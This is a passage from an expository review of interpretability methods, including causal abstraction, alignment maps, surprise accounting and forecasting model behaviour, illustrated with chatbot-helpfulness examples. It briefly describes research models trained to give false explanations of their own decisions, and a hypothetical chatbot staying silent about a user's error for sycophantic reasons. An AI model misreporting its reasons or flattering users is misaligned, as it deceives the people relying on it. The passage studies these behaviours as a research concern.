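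Their simplest example is a network that computes "and" with two hidden neurons. Its first layer rotates the pair of inputs by 20°, so (0, 1) becomes (−0.34, 0.94) and (1, 1) becomes (0.60, 1.28). The network outputs "true" if the two activations add up to more than 1.8. If the first neuron held the first input, copying its value from the run on (1, 1) into the run on (0, 1) would change the output to "true". But the sum is only 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the output is still "false". The swap fails because each neuron holds a mixture of both inputs. If a researcher undoes the rotation, swaps the first coordinate and rotates the result again, the network outputs "true".

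In a larger network nobody knows the right rotation, so the method learns one:

1. The researcher writes down an algorithm, picks one of its variables, and chooses a layer and a number of coordinates, *k*, that might hold it.
2. They draw pairs of inputs, a base and a source, and use the algorithm to work out what the output should be after each swap.
3. They run both inputs through the network, whose weights stay fixed, and multiply the activations at the chosen layer by a rotation matrix *R*. They replace *k* of the base's rotated coordinates with the source's, rotate back, and let the run finish.
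4. They compare the network's output with the algorithm's and adjust *R* by gradient descent to reduce the mismatch.
5. When the mismatch stops falling, they report the interchange intervention accuracy.

The activation after a swap is

*h*′ = *R*⁻¹(*K R h*(base) + *S R h*(source))

where *S* keeps the *k* swapped coordinates and *K* keeps the rest. Because training adjusts *R* to make the hypothesis succeed, the score shows how well the algorithm can be made to fit, and a rival needs an equally thorough search before anyone compares the two.

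Geiger and colleagues trained a small network to take two pairs of objects and output "true" if both pairs match or neither does. They then tested three algorithms that solve this task as rival explanations of the network. With 16 neurons in a layer and eight coordinates per variable, the algorithm that computes both equalities scored 100% in the first layer. One that computes only the left equality as an intermediate step scored 90%, and one that stores only the first object scored 52%, where chance is 50%. With 32 neurons and 16 coordinates, the accounts with one and two equalities tied at 99%. These two accounts are compatible, because a network that computes both equalities also computes the left one. The account with one equality is a less detailed description of the same process.

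Their other experiment produced a more serious tie between explanations. They gave BERT, an early language model, pairs of sentences that differed in one word. An algorithm with a variable for whether one word implies the other, as "dog" implies "mammal", reached 100% accuracy. But a further search split the same coordinates into two parts that held the identities of the two words, with 98% accuracy. The activations were storing each word separately, and the perfect score had not distinguished this from storing the relation between them.

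### What happens with a more flexible map

A rotation is one kind of alignment map, which is a translation between a network's activations and the variables of an algorithm. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the map to be a rotation, or even linear. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if researchers allow any reversible map, and proved that any network can then align perfectly with any algorithm for its task. The proof needs five assumptions:

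- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- Every layer gives different inputs different activations.
- At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to assign some to each variable in the algorithm.
- The network solves the task.

These conditions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues show that, ignoring rounding errors, transformers that haven't been trained yet almost certainly meet the condition on different activations. The condition on outputs can fail in theory, though language models seem to meet it in practice.

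Roughly, the proof works because activations that differ for every input reveal which input the network received. A flexible enough map can identify the input from the activations, compute the algorithm's variable itself, and, after a swap, choose an activation that produces the desired output. The map then computes the algorithm, while the network only encodes the input and turns activations into outputs. Sutter and colleagues call this a form of extreme overfitting.

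They also trained such maps. On the task with four objects, a non-linear map reached over 80% on a network with random weights. They then tested Pythia, a family of small language models, on sentences in which two people are introduced and one gives something to the other, so the next word should be the recipient's name. The hypothesised algorithm has one variable, recording the order of the names. Non-linear maps aligned this algorithm perfectly with untrained models of every size. The maps also aligned it, less accurately, with fully trained models of 31 million and 70 million parameters that cannot do the task. In the 410-million-parameter model, which starts to learn the task at about training step 3,000, an eight-layer map scored near 100% at every step, including before training began.

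Practice does not always match the theory. The algorithm that only stores the first object stayed near 50% accuracy with every map the team trained, which they attributed to the maps' limited capacity. Accuracy was also low when they trained the map on one set of names and tested it on another. The near-perfect maps had passed a held-out test that used new sentences but familiar names. So new data reveals an overfitted map only if it differs from the training data in a relevant way, which for helpfulness might mean new topics, kinds of user or types of request.

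The natural reply is to restrict the map. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) does this by defining implementation relative to a permitted class of maps. Most researchers permit linear maps, partly because later layers can easily read linear information. According to the paper, there was no known example of a pretrained language model storing a causal variable non-linearly. Sutter and colleagues are less comfortable assuming linearity and cite growing evidence that networks encode some concepts non-linearly. Researchers who permit only linear maps may miss those concepts, but they have no principled way to decide which non-linear maps to allow.

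A linear map can also mislead. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, ask what it would take to make an English model appear to choose "is" after "man" and "are" after "woman". Suppose, with invented numbers, that one coordinate is −3 for "man" and 3 for "woman", and no later layer uses it. Another coordinate sets the verb, with negative values giving "is" and positive values "are", and it is −1 for both words. An alignment map can define a new coordinate at 45° to these two. Replacing its value in the "man" run with its value from the "woman" run adds 3, half the gender difference of 6, to the verb coordinate. The verb coordinate rises from −1 to 2, so "is" becomes "are", even though the model itself never connects the two original coordinates.

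The team call this a parasite feature, and used linear maps to find real examples in pretrained models, on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. They conclude that matching an algorithm under intervention is necessary for a faithful explanation but not sufficient, even with a linear map. The danger is probably greater for helpfulness, because a chatbot has many directions that separate one kind of request from another and many that change a reply's tone or length, so a search could join many unrelated pairs.

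### Choosing among the survivors

When several explanations pass, the simplest is the obvious choice. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* gives a good reason to accept a simple algorithm even if it fits slightly worse. Suppose a network compares pairs of faces correctly except for one pair, which it wrongly treats as matching. A more complicated algorithm that includes this exception fits perfectly, but under it the network never makes a mistake. Only the simpler algorithm, "check whether the faces match", lets us say that the network misrepresented the pair. But simplicity depends on what researchers count. In the exclusive-or network, both circuits have two hidden neurons, so counting neurons can't separate them. Sutter and colleagues point out that researchers had the same argument about probes, which are classifiers trained to read information out of activations,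 and never agreed how to weigh a probe's accuracy against its complexity.

Some rival explanations describe the same process at different levels, as with the accounts in which the model computes one equality or two. Hu and colleagues recommend treating the level itself as a hypothesis. If a single neuron appears to explain a behaviour, researchers should check whether the other neurons also carry the information, and if a pattern across many neurons appears to explain it, they should check whether a few suffice. The description that remains stable when conditions change is the better candidate. Hu and colleagues cite work in which circuit-level algorithms stayed fairly consistent over training while the components carrying them out changed. Two teams that name different components of a chatbot may therefore agree about the procedure. But this settles disputes only between compatible accounts,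 and computing "at least one, but not both" is still a different procedure from computing "one without the other".

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, want researchers to state the assumptions they make when they pick one explanation. A test score describes what changed after an intervention, but linking that change to one particular mechanism requires a further argument. For activation patching, the argument assumes that the chosen parts account for every causal route, that patching doesn't activate a dormant route, and that the behavioural measure reflects the property of interest. The exclusive-or network violates the first assumption whenever a researcher studies only one pair of neurons. For helpfulness, the third assumption is the most doubtful, because people's preferences corresponded poorly to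 what helped them in the trials by Balepur and colleagues.

Lin and Liu audited ten papers and found no section devoted to such assumptions and no full test of one. Eight of the ten used a validation score, wholly or partly, in place of the missing argument. Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately, and a single person coded them, so the figures don't estimate how common the problem is. A larger audit of 30 papers also found no dedicated sections, but this is weak evidence because the coders read only abstracts and basic details, where you wouldn't expect to find one. The two coders agreed on how far a paper disclosed its assumptions for only 57% of the papers.

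The proposed remedy has five parts. Authors should say in the abstract whether their claim is causal, name the strategy that supports it, and list their assumptions with reasons for believing them. They should test each core assumption, show how the results change without it, or say what finding would count against it. They should also discuss how their conclusions change if an assumption fails. These disclosures show other researchers where to look for a rival explanation, though they don't establish which explanation is correct. For example, if a paper states the assumption that no other direction can produce the behaviour, a natural next experiment is to search for one.

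### Surprise accounting

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation, proposed a way to put simplicity and accuracy on one scale. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* measures both in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question:

total surprise = bits needed to state the explanation + bits of behaviour it leaves unexplained

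ARC's example is a circuit of logic gates with eight inputs that outputs "true" for all 256 input combinations. With no explanation, each output is treated as a coin toss that came up "true", so the total is 256 bits. Noting that the last gate is an "or" adds 1 bit to the explanation, since it might have been an "and". An "or" gate with random inputs outputs "true" three-quarters of the time, which leaves about 106 bits unexplained, for a total of 107.25. Describing a pattern in the "not" gates takes another 15 bits and lowers the total only to 107.17. Adding a pattern in the remaining gates takes 7 more bits and shows that the bottom half of the circuit always computes the opposite of the top half. One of the two must be true, so nothing remains to explain, and the total falls to 23 bits. A mostly complete explanation can therefore score hardly better than a crude one.

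We can use the same sum to compare two explanations of helpful replies. Suppose a chatbot sometimes asks a question before it answers, and users find this helpful (the numbers here are invented). Two teams find the same direction in its activations, and ablating the direction stops the questions. One team thinks the direction represents how short the user's message is, and the other thinks it represents whether a fact needed for the answer is missing. Short messages usually leave out a needed fact, so the two explanations make the same prediction for 990 of 1,000 ordinary messages. The missing-fact explanation is right on the ten where they differ.

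If an account is right on a share *p* of *n* messages, the behaviour that it leaves unexplained is

*n* × [*p* log₂(1/*p*) + (1 − *p*) log₂(1/(1 − *p*))] bits

| Explanation | Bits to state it | Correct out of 1,000 | Bits left unexplained | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Not applicable | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Message length | 10 | 950 | 286 | 296 |
| Missing fact | 60 | 960 | 242 | 302 |

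The length account is six bits shorter in total, although it predicts slightly worse. If both accounts kept predicting at the same rates, the missing-fact account would become the shorter one after about 1,130 messages. It would already be shorter if its idea took 50 bits to state instead of 60, and there is no agreed way to count the bits for an idea like "a fact needed for the answer". Even in ARC's circuit, counting 1 bit for the last gate assumes that it could only have been "and" or "or".

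Each team should also count the bits needed to specify the direction itself. At eight bits per entry, a direction with 4,096 entries takes 32,768 bits unless the team can derive it from something shorter. This adds the same amount to both accounts, so their ranking doesn't change. For 1,000 yes-or-no choices, however, it makes both accounts much worse than no explanation. Counting bits in a similar way would also weigh heavily against the flexible alignment maps that Sutter and colleagues fitted to untrained models, since those maps have many free parameters.

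### When rivals differ only on rare inputs

For many purposes the dispute about message length wouldn't matter. If the developers only want the chatbot to ask fewer questions, they can weaken the direction without knowing what it represents. According to Joshi and colleagues, Neel Nanda and others took this view of the whole field in 2025, proposing that researchers choose practical tasks that stand in for their real goal and judge their methods by the results. This approach has had successes. Concepts that researchers extracted from a chess program improved the play of grandmasters, and steering can make a model refuse requests. If two explanations agree on every prediction that anyone will rely on, looking for the one true account may be a waste of effort.

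Joshi and colleagues agree that different uses need different amounts of identification. Classifying messages requires only separating two groups. Steering may require only finding the right subspace, without telling apart the directions inside it. Editing one piece of knowledge requires identifying the individual element. But they argue that success on a practical task supports a wider conclusion only if it rules out explanations that would do equally well on that task and then fail on the real goal. They cite model edits that stopped working when someone rephrased the prompt, and probes that failed on new kinds of data.

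Suppose a parent writes the chatbot three paragraphs about a child's fever and asks how much medicine to give, but leaves out the child's weight. The length account predicts that the chatbot will answer straight away, while the missing-fact account predicts that it will ask for the weight. Messages like this are so rare that the two accounts almost tie on ordinary traffic, and the length account scored better under surprise accounting. But a developer needs to know which account is right to judge whether the chatbot can safely give advice on doses.

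The developer could write 40 long messages that lack an essential fact and 40 short ones that lack nothing, so that the accounts disagree on all 80. Suppose the chatbot behaves as the missing-fact account predicts on 76 of them. If each account's predictions are given the same confidence as on ordinary messages, the length account leaves 329 bits unexplained and the missing-fact account leaves 23. These 80 messages therefore favour the missing-fact account by about 306 bits, whereas 1,000 ordinary messages favoured the length account by six. The pragmatic position is compatible with this result, provided that "every prediction that matters" includes predictions about messages the chatbot has hardly ever received.

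Nobody can write such messages without first thinking of the rival account. Testing whether people can use an explanation to estimate how often a rare behaviour occurs would not require a rival. *Low probability estimation*, a talk on work that began at ARC, reports that methods using a model's internals estimate low probabilities better than naive sampling does. The team has since conjectured that for anything people can estimate by random sampling, there is a method using the network's structure that does at least as well. So far they are studying this in small networks with random weights, which have no helpful behaviour to explain.

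## Can the explanation predict behaviour on new inputs?

A correct explanation of how a chatbot writes its replies should help someone predict replies it hasn't written yet. Testing this doesn't require a reference algorithm, because the predictions can be checked against the chatbot's actual replies.

However, people can often predict a chatbot's behaviour without any explanation of how it works. Anyone who has watched it refuse a hundred requests for malware can predict the next refusal. Researchers should therefore credit an explanation only with the predictions it makes more accurate.

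### How to run the test

1. The team freezes the explanation. They write it down in full, including the layer, the direction and any threshold, and change nothing afterwards.
2. They choose new inputs, including some on which rival explanations disagree.
3. They record a prediction for each input before running the chatbot. Each one concerns something easy to check, such as whether the reply contains a question.
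4. A second forecaster, who sees the chatbot's past behaviour but not the explanation, makes predictions for the same inputs.
5. The team runs the chatbot and scores both sets of predictions. The difference in accuracy is what the explanation adds.

The method for turning an explanation into predictions can distort the result. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, study this problem in models that work from tables of features, such as a model that prices a house from its size and age. An explanation of such a model gives the effect of each feature. Selbæk and Hammer add up these effects and compare the total with the model's output on unseen data, adjusting only the overall level. They avoid using a trainable learner because it could recover patterns that the explanation doesn't contain, and the score would then depend partly on the learner's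 ability. However, their fixed method misses any interaction between features because it only adds up single effects.

Nobody has a fixed formula for turning an English sentence about a chatbot into predictions, so a capable reader has to make them. That reader could guess many of the replies without the explanation. The simplest way to correct for this is to have the same reader predict the replies with and without the explanation, and compare the accuracy.

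### An example with a cover letter

Suppose people ask a chatbot to fix the grammar in their cover letters. Some letters contain a bigger mistake, such as the wrong company name, which the chatbot mentions to some users but not others. One team finds a direction in the chatbot's activations whose value at the end of the user's message correlates with whether the chatbot mentions the mistake. They think the direction represents whether the user can still change the letter, and that the chatbot stays quiet when it is too late. A rival team thinks it represents how pleased the user sounds, and that the chatbot stays quiet to avoid spoiling the user's mood. The developer wants to know which team is right, because staying quiet would be tactful for the first reason but sycophantic for the second.

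In ordinary messages, people with a draft tend to sound unsure and people who have sent the letter tend to sound relieved. So the first team writes 100 messages that separate whether the letter has been sent from how the user feels about it. One user writes, "I love this letter and I'm sending it tomorrow." Another writes, "I sent this an hour ago and now I'm worried about it." The first account predicts that the chatbot will mention the mistake only to the first user, and the rival predicts that it will mention it only to the second. The behaviour-only forecaster is a language model given 50 earlier ordinary messages and a record of what the chatbot did each time.

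| Basis of the forecast | Correct on 100 ordinary messages | Correct on 100 messages where the accounts disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Always guess the commoner outcome | 60 | 50 |
| Past behaviour only | 88 | 55 |
| The user can still change the letter | 90 | 81 |
| The user sounds pleased | 89 | 19 |

The first account adds two points on ordinary messages, which could be luck, and 26 points on unusual ones. This is good evidence against the rival but weaker evidence for the first account, because the direction might represent whether the user wrote in the past tense, which would give the same predictions for both messages quoted above. The 26 points also depend on what the other forecaster has seen, since it might have worked out the pattern by itself after reading 20 of the unusual messages. None of these figures measure whether mentioning the mistake helps anyone.

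### How much do internal tools add?

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested whether interpretability tools improve on predictions made from a model's behaviour alone. They trained 720 copies of a small language model to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten listed attributes. Each copy followed its own hidden rule, which used one to four of the attributes. GPT-5.1 saw ten of a copy's decisions and wrote a rule that might explain them. GPT-4.1 then applied that rule to 90 new cases. In some runs, GPT-5.1 also saw the output of one interpretability tool on the same ten cases.

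With past decisions alone, the forecasts were right 75.0% of the time. The best tool was relevance patching, which estimates how much each attribute contributed to a decision. It raised accuracy to 79.7%, and a simpler method of the same kind raised it to 77.9%. With four other internal tools, accuracy was slightly lower, at 73.3% to 74.9%. A program that used only the ten decisions and the general form of the rules, with no information from inside the model, reached 77.1% by taking a vote among a sample of rules that fitted those decisions.

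These figures are for models trained only to give decisions. The team trained other copies to explain their decisions too, some truthfully and some with a false rule. Asking a truthful copy for its reasons gave 81.8% accuracy, better than any internal tool. Asking a misleading one gave 73.1%, worse than ignoring what it said. A fair baseline therefore includes asking the chatbot why it did something, or a tool may get the credit for information that a question would have produced. *Pando* calls this the elicitation confounder and puts a limit on what a tool can add:

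gain in accuracy ≤ √(½ × *I*)

Here *I* is the information that the tool's output provides about the model's next decision, beyond what the forecaster already knows from past decisions, the model's own explanation and the new input. It is measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). If *I* is 0.02, even a perfect forecaster gains at most 10 percentage points. If the output contains only what the forecaster already knows, *I* and the gain are both zero.

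Relevance patching helped more when evidence was scarce, adding about ten points with three past decisions instead of ten. It also helped more with identifying the right attributes than with predicting decisions. For rules with four attributes, the score for naming the right ones rose from 34.0% to 56.7%, but forecast accuracy rose only from 57.2% to 60.8%, because the forecaster still didn't know the exact thresholds. So an explanation can be right about which parts matter but still too vague to predict much. An explanation of helpfulness that specifies a direction but no threshold is likely to have the same problem.

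### Forecasting which rule a model has learned

Just as people's votes may not distinguish a reward for quality from one for length, a model's training data may fit two rules equally well, and the difference appears only on inputs where the rules conflict. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, created a small version of this situation. They trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject strings of up to 40 brackets. There were two possible rules:

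- The counting rule accepts a string with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets.
- The nesting rule also requires that, reading from the left, the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones.

Every training string satisfied both rules, like "(())", or neither, like "(()(". All the models classified such strings with at least 99% accuracy. Li and colleagues then tested them on 1,000 strings like "())(", which the counting rule accepts and the nesting rule rejects. Sixty-six models accepted every string, so they were counting, and 28 rejected at least 90%. Another 18 classified these strings by the first bracket alone, though none of them did so on strings like those in training, where that shortcut would have failed. Many of the rest rejected some of the strings, but fewer than 90%.

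Li and colleagues wanted to predict these results using only the models' internals on familiar strings. Each layer of a transformer has several attention heads, each with its own pattern of drawing on earlier tokens. In some models, a head attending from the end of a string distinguished the positions where closing brackets had outnumbered opening ones from the other positions. The researchers called a head hierarchical if it did this on at least 80% of the relevant strings. They predicted that a model with such a head would follow the nesting rule.

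Among the 180 models with two or three layers, the forecast had a precision of 0.96, so 96% of the models with a hierarchical head rejected most of the unfamiliar strings. Its recall was 0.68, so it identified 68% of the models that rejected most of those strings. The other 32% apparently followed the nesting rule without a head that the researchers could detect.

To compare this with other forecasts, they used AUC-ROC, the chance that a forecaster ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose a forecaster gives two nesting models scores of 0.9 and 0.6, and two other models 0.7 and 0.2. The nesting model scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC-ROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

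| Basis of the forecast | AUC-ROC, random split of models | AUC-ROC, new training settings |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Five general attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings only | 0.95 | 0.54 |

The last row is the equivalent of a behaviour-only forecaster. It uses earlier models' behaviour, their numbers of layers and heads, and the strength of their weight decay, a training setting that keeps weights small. When the new models shared their settings with earlier ones, this record gave better forecasts than the models' internals did. When Li and colleagues held out every model with a particular combination of depth and weight decay, the record was almost useless, while the internals were still somewhat useful. Developers who change their training methods with each new chatbot are closer to this held-out case. The general statistics in the second row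 did slightly better than the hierarchical head, without any account of what the heads were doing.

The team repeated the study with 79 small language models trained to turn English statements into questions. In the training sentences, moving the first auxiliary verb to the front gave the same answer as moving the main auxiliary. The rules differ on "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", where the first-verb rule produces "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?" This time the attention head used for prediction was one that attended to the main auxiliary just before the model wrote its question, and 59 of the models had such a head. Predicting which rule a model would follow from whether it had this head gave a precision of 0.76, a recall of 0.85 and an AUC-ROC of 0.76.

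The precision and recall imply that about 53 of the 79 models favoured the main-verb rule, so always guessing that rule would have been right 67% of the time. The forecast based on the head was right about 72% of the time, which is only about five percentage points better. Still, the models differed only in their random starting weights and the order of their training data, so their settings gave no clue about which rule each would favour.

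### When a predictive part works against the behaviour

Something can predict an outcome while working against it, as fire engines are a good sign of a large fire but make it smaller. Li and colleagues found a similar pattern when they ablated the heads in the bracket models by making each head attend equally to all earlier tokens.

The hierarchical heads were of two main types. A violation-detecting head always attended more to the positions where closing brackets had outnumbered opening ones. A sign-matching head did so only if the final position was itself a violation, and otherwise attended to the acceptable positions. Both types were more common in models that followed the nesting rule. Ablating these heads made models with violation-detecting heads follow the rule less often, but made models with sign-matching heads follow it more often, so the sign-matching heads had been suppressing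 the rule. Li and colleagues suggest that sign-matching heads are a side effect of learning to nest, or that they malfunction on unfamiliar strings.

The reversal appeared when the team sorted heads by their behaviour on the unfamiliar strings. When the team instead sorted them by their behaviour on familiar strings, as in the original forecast, ablating either type tended to weaken nesting. This is partly because a quarter of the sign-matching heads changed their pattern on unfamiliar strings and began to favour violations. In the question-forming models, ablating the telltale heads changed the use of the main-verb rule by less than one percentage point.

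A successful forecast doesn't show that the part of the model used to make it produces the behaviour. In the cover-letter example, the direction could predict the chatbot's silence very well while pushing it slightly towards speaking up. A developer could still use the direction as a warning, but removing it to make the chatbot more forthcoming would make the chatbot slightly less forthcoming.

Testing an ablation only on familiar inputs can also hide a part's role. Flattening all the attention in the bracket models had large effects on unfamiliar strings but lowered accuracy on familiar ones by just 0.6% on average. The two effects were only weakly correlated (0.24). Li and colleagues suspect that backup circuits compensate on familiar strings but become unreliable on unfamiliar ones.

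### Forecasting mistakes from causal variables

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, reach a more favourable conclusion about causes. They predicted whether individual answers from one model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, would be correct. For each task, they took an algorithm from earlier research and used distributed alignment search to locate its main variable in the model.

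One task is a version of the name-completion task that Sutter and colleagues gave to Pythia. In "Anna and Ben were working at the office. Anna decided to give a book to", the answer is Ben, so the variable for the order of the names should hold "second". The researchers copy this variable's activations from the new prompt into runs on other prompts that the model has already answered correctly, a method they call counterfactual simulation. If the variable holds "second", a run about Carla and David should now produce David. The more reliably these swaps produce the predicted names, the more likely the model is to answer the new prompt correctly.

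Their other method, value probing, takes less compute. They train a simple classifier to label the same activations "first" or "second". If the classifier has low confidence on a new prompt, they predict that the model will make a mistake.

The five tasks were completing sentences with names, checking whether a price falls in a range, matching cities to countries, answering multiple-choice exam questions, and obeying an instruction not to discuss Harry Potter. The team tested each task on familiar prompts and on two kinds of altered prompt, with changes such as typing errors or a different language. They compared their methods with the model's confidence (the probability it gave to its answer) and with classifiers trained on activations chosen without regard to their causal role.

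Counterfactual simulation did best in eight of the ten altered settings and improved average AUC-ROC by 13.84% over the earlier methods. It did better because its scores stayed stable in settings where the other methods' scores fell. For example, the team showed the model two sample cities before asking about a third. When the samples came from Vietnam, the best confidence score and counterfactual simulation both had an AUC-ROC of 0.93. When they came from Suriname, the model made more mistakes and the confidence score's AUC-ROC fell to 0.74, while counterfactual simulation's stayed at 0.93.

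Huang and colleagues also found that locations in the network with higher interchange intervention accuracy generally gave better forecasts. However, some early layers had almost perfect interchange intervention accuracy and still forecast the model's mistakes poorly, probably because the model computes the values there easily whether or not it goes on to answer correctly. If two locations have equal interchange intervention accuracy, the researchers suggest preferring the one that forecasts better.

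These results are consistent with those of Li and colleagues, who compared many models and asked which rule each had learned. A side effect of learning a rule can identify the models that learned it. Huang and colleagues asked when a single model would go wrong, and checking whether the model had computed the value it needed helped them predict this. Most questions about a deployed chatbot are also about when a single model will go wrong.

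Their methods need a known algorithm and correct answers, and helpfulness has neither. The team used the correct answers to choose the prompts that receive the swapped activations and to score the forecasts. Helpfulness also has no outcome that a program can read from the reply. Even on these five tasks, the team discarded invalid or undecided answers, which were less than 10% of the total.

Partial knowledge of the algorithm can be enough, but the benefit is smaller. For the exam questions, which ranged from algebra to international law, the researchers knew only how the model picks an option from a list. Counterfactual simulation scored 0.785 on familiar questions, below the 0.810 of the model's own confidence. When the researchers added a distracting option, counterfactual simulation led by 0.810 to 0.770. On the Harry Potter task, the closest of the five to following a user's wishes,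 it led by 0.772 to 0.739 when they reworded the prompt, but this gap was smaller than the variation between runs.

For a narrower question, such as whether a user's stated preference applies, researchers could find the variable that represents the answer and predict that the chatbot will make mistakes when the variable's value is unclear.

### Can a reader simulate a neuron?

Many explanations of language models are short descriptions of single neurons, such as "active on references to Colorado". *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) introduced an automatic way to score them. GPT-4 read passages marked with a neuron's activations and wrote a description. It then received only the description and some text, and predicted how active the neuron would be on each token. The score measured how closely these predictions followed the real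 activations.

The team did this for all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. According to OpenAI, just over 1,000 of the descriptions, about one in 300, scored at least 0.8, and the vast majority scored poorly. Even the best descriptions were unreliable. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) examined the top 0.6% and found that neurons were active 64% of the time when their descriptions implied they would be, and that the descriptions missed half of the cases in which the neurons were active.

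Results have improved a great deal since then. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, November 2026), a study from the interpretability company Goodfire, used AI agents that ran experiments on neurons before describing them. The neurons came from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a much larger and more modern model than GPT-2. Using the descriptions, a judge model could tell passages that activated a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. The agents could also write passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion tokens, which is a hard test because the passages had to be new.

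The 95% is easier to achieve when the other passages are random. A judge can easily tell a passage about Colorado from a random one, and would do nearly as well with a description that wrongly said "western American states". The judge would need passages about Utah to separate the two descriptions. High scores on this kind of test can also have little to do with what a model has learned. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) found that in many settings common scores for learned features were no better for trained models than for models with random weights.

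### Predicting activity is not the same as predicting replies

A perfect description of when a neuron is active may still give no information about what the model will write. OpenAI's example is a neuron that is active on full stops. It might make the next word start with a capital letter, or it might keep count of the sentences, and the description would get the same score in either case. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) gives a real case from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One neuron pushes the model towards the word "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for a password-cracking program called John the Ripper, but the automatic description of when the neuron is active doesn't mention John. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduces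 a method that describes a whole activation in words and checks whether another model can rebuild the activation from them. Rebuilding an activation doesn't by itself show how the original model uses it.

Researchers can connect activity to behaviour by putting the simulated activations back into the model. If the descriptions captured everything that mattered, the model would behave almost as before, as the research group EleutherAI explains. Tigges and colleagues tried this with single neurons. Ablating a neuron damages the model's predictions, and simulated values repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired, at least where the neuron was strongly active. This is better evidence than a match between activations, because errors count only to the extent that they affect the output. But the measure covers text prediction in general. For the cover letters, the team would replace the direction's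 real values with values simulated from "the user can still change the letter", then check whether the chatbot still mentions the mistake to the same people.

In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a reply to the Goodfire work, testingthewaters (2026) asks whether an explanation helps us predict what a model will do better than simply reading the prompt, and which texts the descriptions came from. The post suggests trying the descriptions on unfamiliar material such as gibberish, system prompts, jailbreaks and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself. For helpfulness, jailbreaks would be a good place to start. People write them to make a chatbot depart from its past behaviour, so a forecaster who relies on that behaviour should do badly.

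## Do interventions still work on cases not used to find the mechanism?

A forecast can be correct even if it relies on a part of the model that works against the behaviour, as the sign-matching heads did in the bracket models. To find out what causes a behaviour, researchers have to change the model's activations. But they usually choose the part, the layer and the size of the change by trying many options on a set of prompts and keeping what works. Success on those prompts is therefore weak evidence, and researchers need to test the same intervention on cases they didn't use in the search.

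For example, a team might claim that a chatbot represents how much a user knows about a subject and adjusts the detail of its reply to match. When a patient and a cardiac nurse both ask what the drug apixaban does, the chatbot explains the word "anticoagulant" only to the patient. The team finds a direction in the model's activations at the end of the user's message, and the value along it is low for beginners and high for experts. They propose that later layers use this value to determine which terms the reply explains.

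### What ablation, patching and steering show

A part is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour fails without it, and sufficient if changing that part alone produces the behaviour. Ablation tests necessity. If the team ablates the direction and the chatbot then explains as much to nurses as to patients, it needed the direction to treat them differently, at least on those prompts. This doesn't show what the direction represents, because ablating something that every reply depends on would also remove the difference, by making all the replies bad. If the ablation has no effect, the direction may still matter, since another part may have compensated.

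Patching tests sufficiency. The team copies the direction's value from the nurse's run into the patient's run. If the reply stops explaining terms, that value was enough to cause the change, but only in combination with the rest of the patient's run, because later layers still had to use the value to produce the reply. The result also depends on how the two prompts differ. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026), a study of multiple-choice questions, explains that the contrasting prompt essentially defines the task under test. If the nurse's message is also calmer than the patient's, patching the whole activation tests calmness and expertise together.

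Steering needs no second prompt, because the researcher adds a chosen amount of the direction to the model's activations. Successful steering shows that the direction can change the output, but not that the model normally uses it this way, because the added amount may be much larger than any ordinary message produces.

According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, the case for a circuit is strong when patching restores the behaviour, ablation removes it, replacing the circuit with a simpler one preserves it, and the effect also appears on held-out examples.

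### A swap between two users

The numbers in this example are invented. The team collects pairs of messages about medicine, cooking and car repair. The two messages in each pair ask the same question, one from a beginner and one from an expert. The team uses half the pairs to find the direction and keeps back the rest, along with every message about tax.

Before running any swaps, the researchers write down what they expect to happen. With the expert's value copied in, a reply to a beginner should explain about as few technical terms as a reply to an expert. The facts should stay the same, and a patient should still get a reply about their own diagnosis. A person who doesn't know which replies involved a swap then counts the technical terms in each reply and marks the ones it explains.

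Without a swap, replies explain 70% of the terms to beginners and 20% to experts. If the swap lowers the beginners' figure to 30%, it has closed 40 of the 50 points between them, or 80% of the gap:

share of gap closed = (beginner − beginner after swap) / (beginner − expert)

This measure plays the role of interchange intervention accuracy for an outcome that comes in degrees.

| Messages | Terms explained to beginners | Terms explained to experts | To beginners after the swap | Share of gap closed |
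|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used to find the direction | 70% | 20% | 30% | 80% |
| New, same topics | 70% | 20% | 32% | 76% |
| Tax | 68% | 18% | 43% | 50% |
| Beginners who use jargon, experts who write plainly | 66% | 26% | 58% | 20% |

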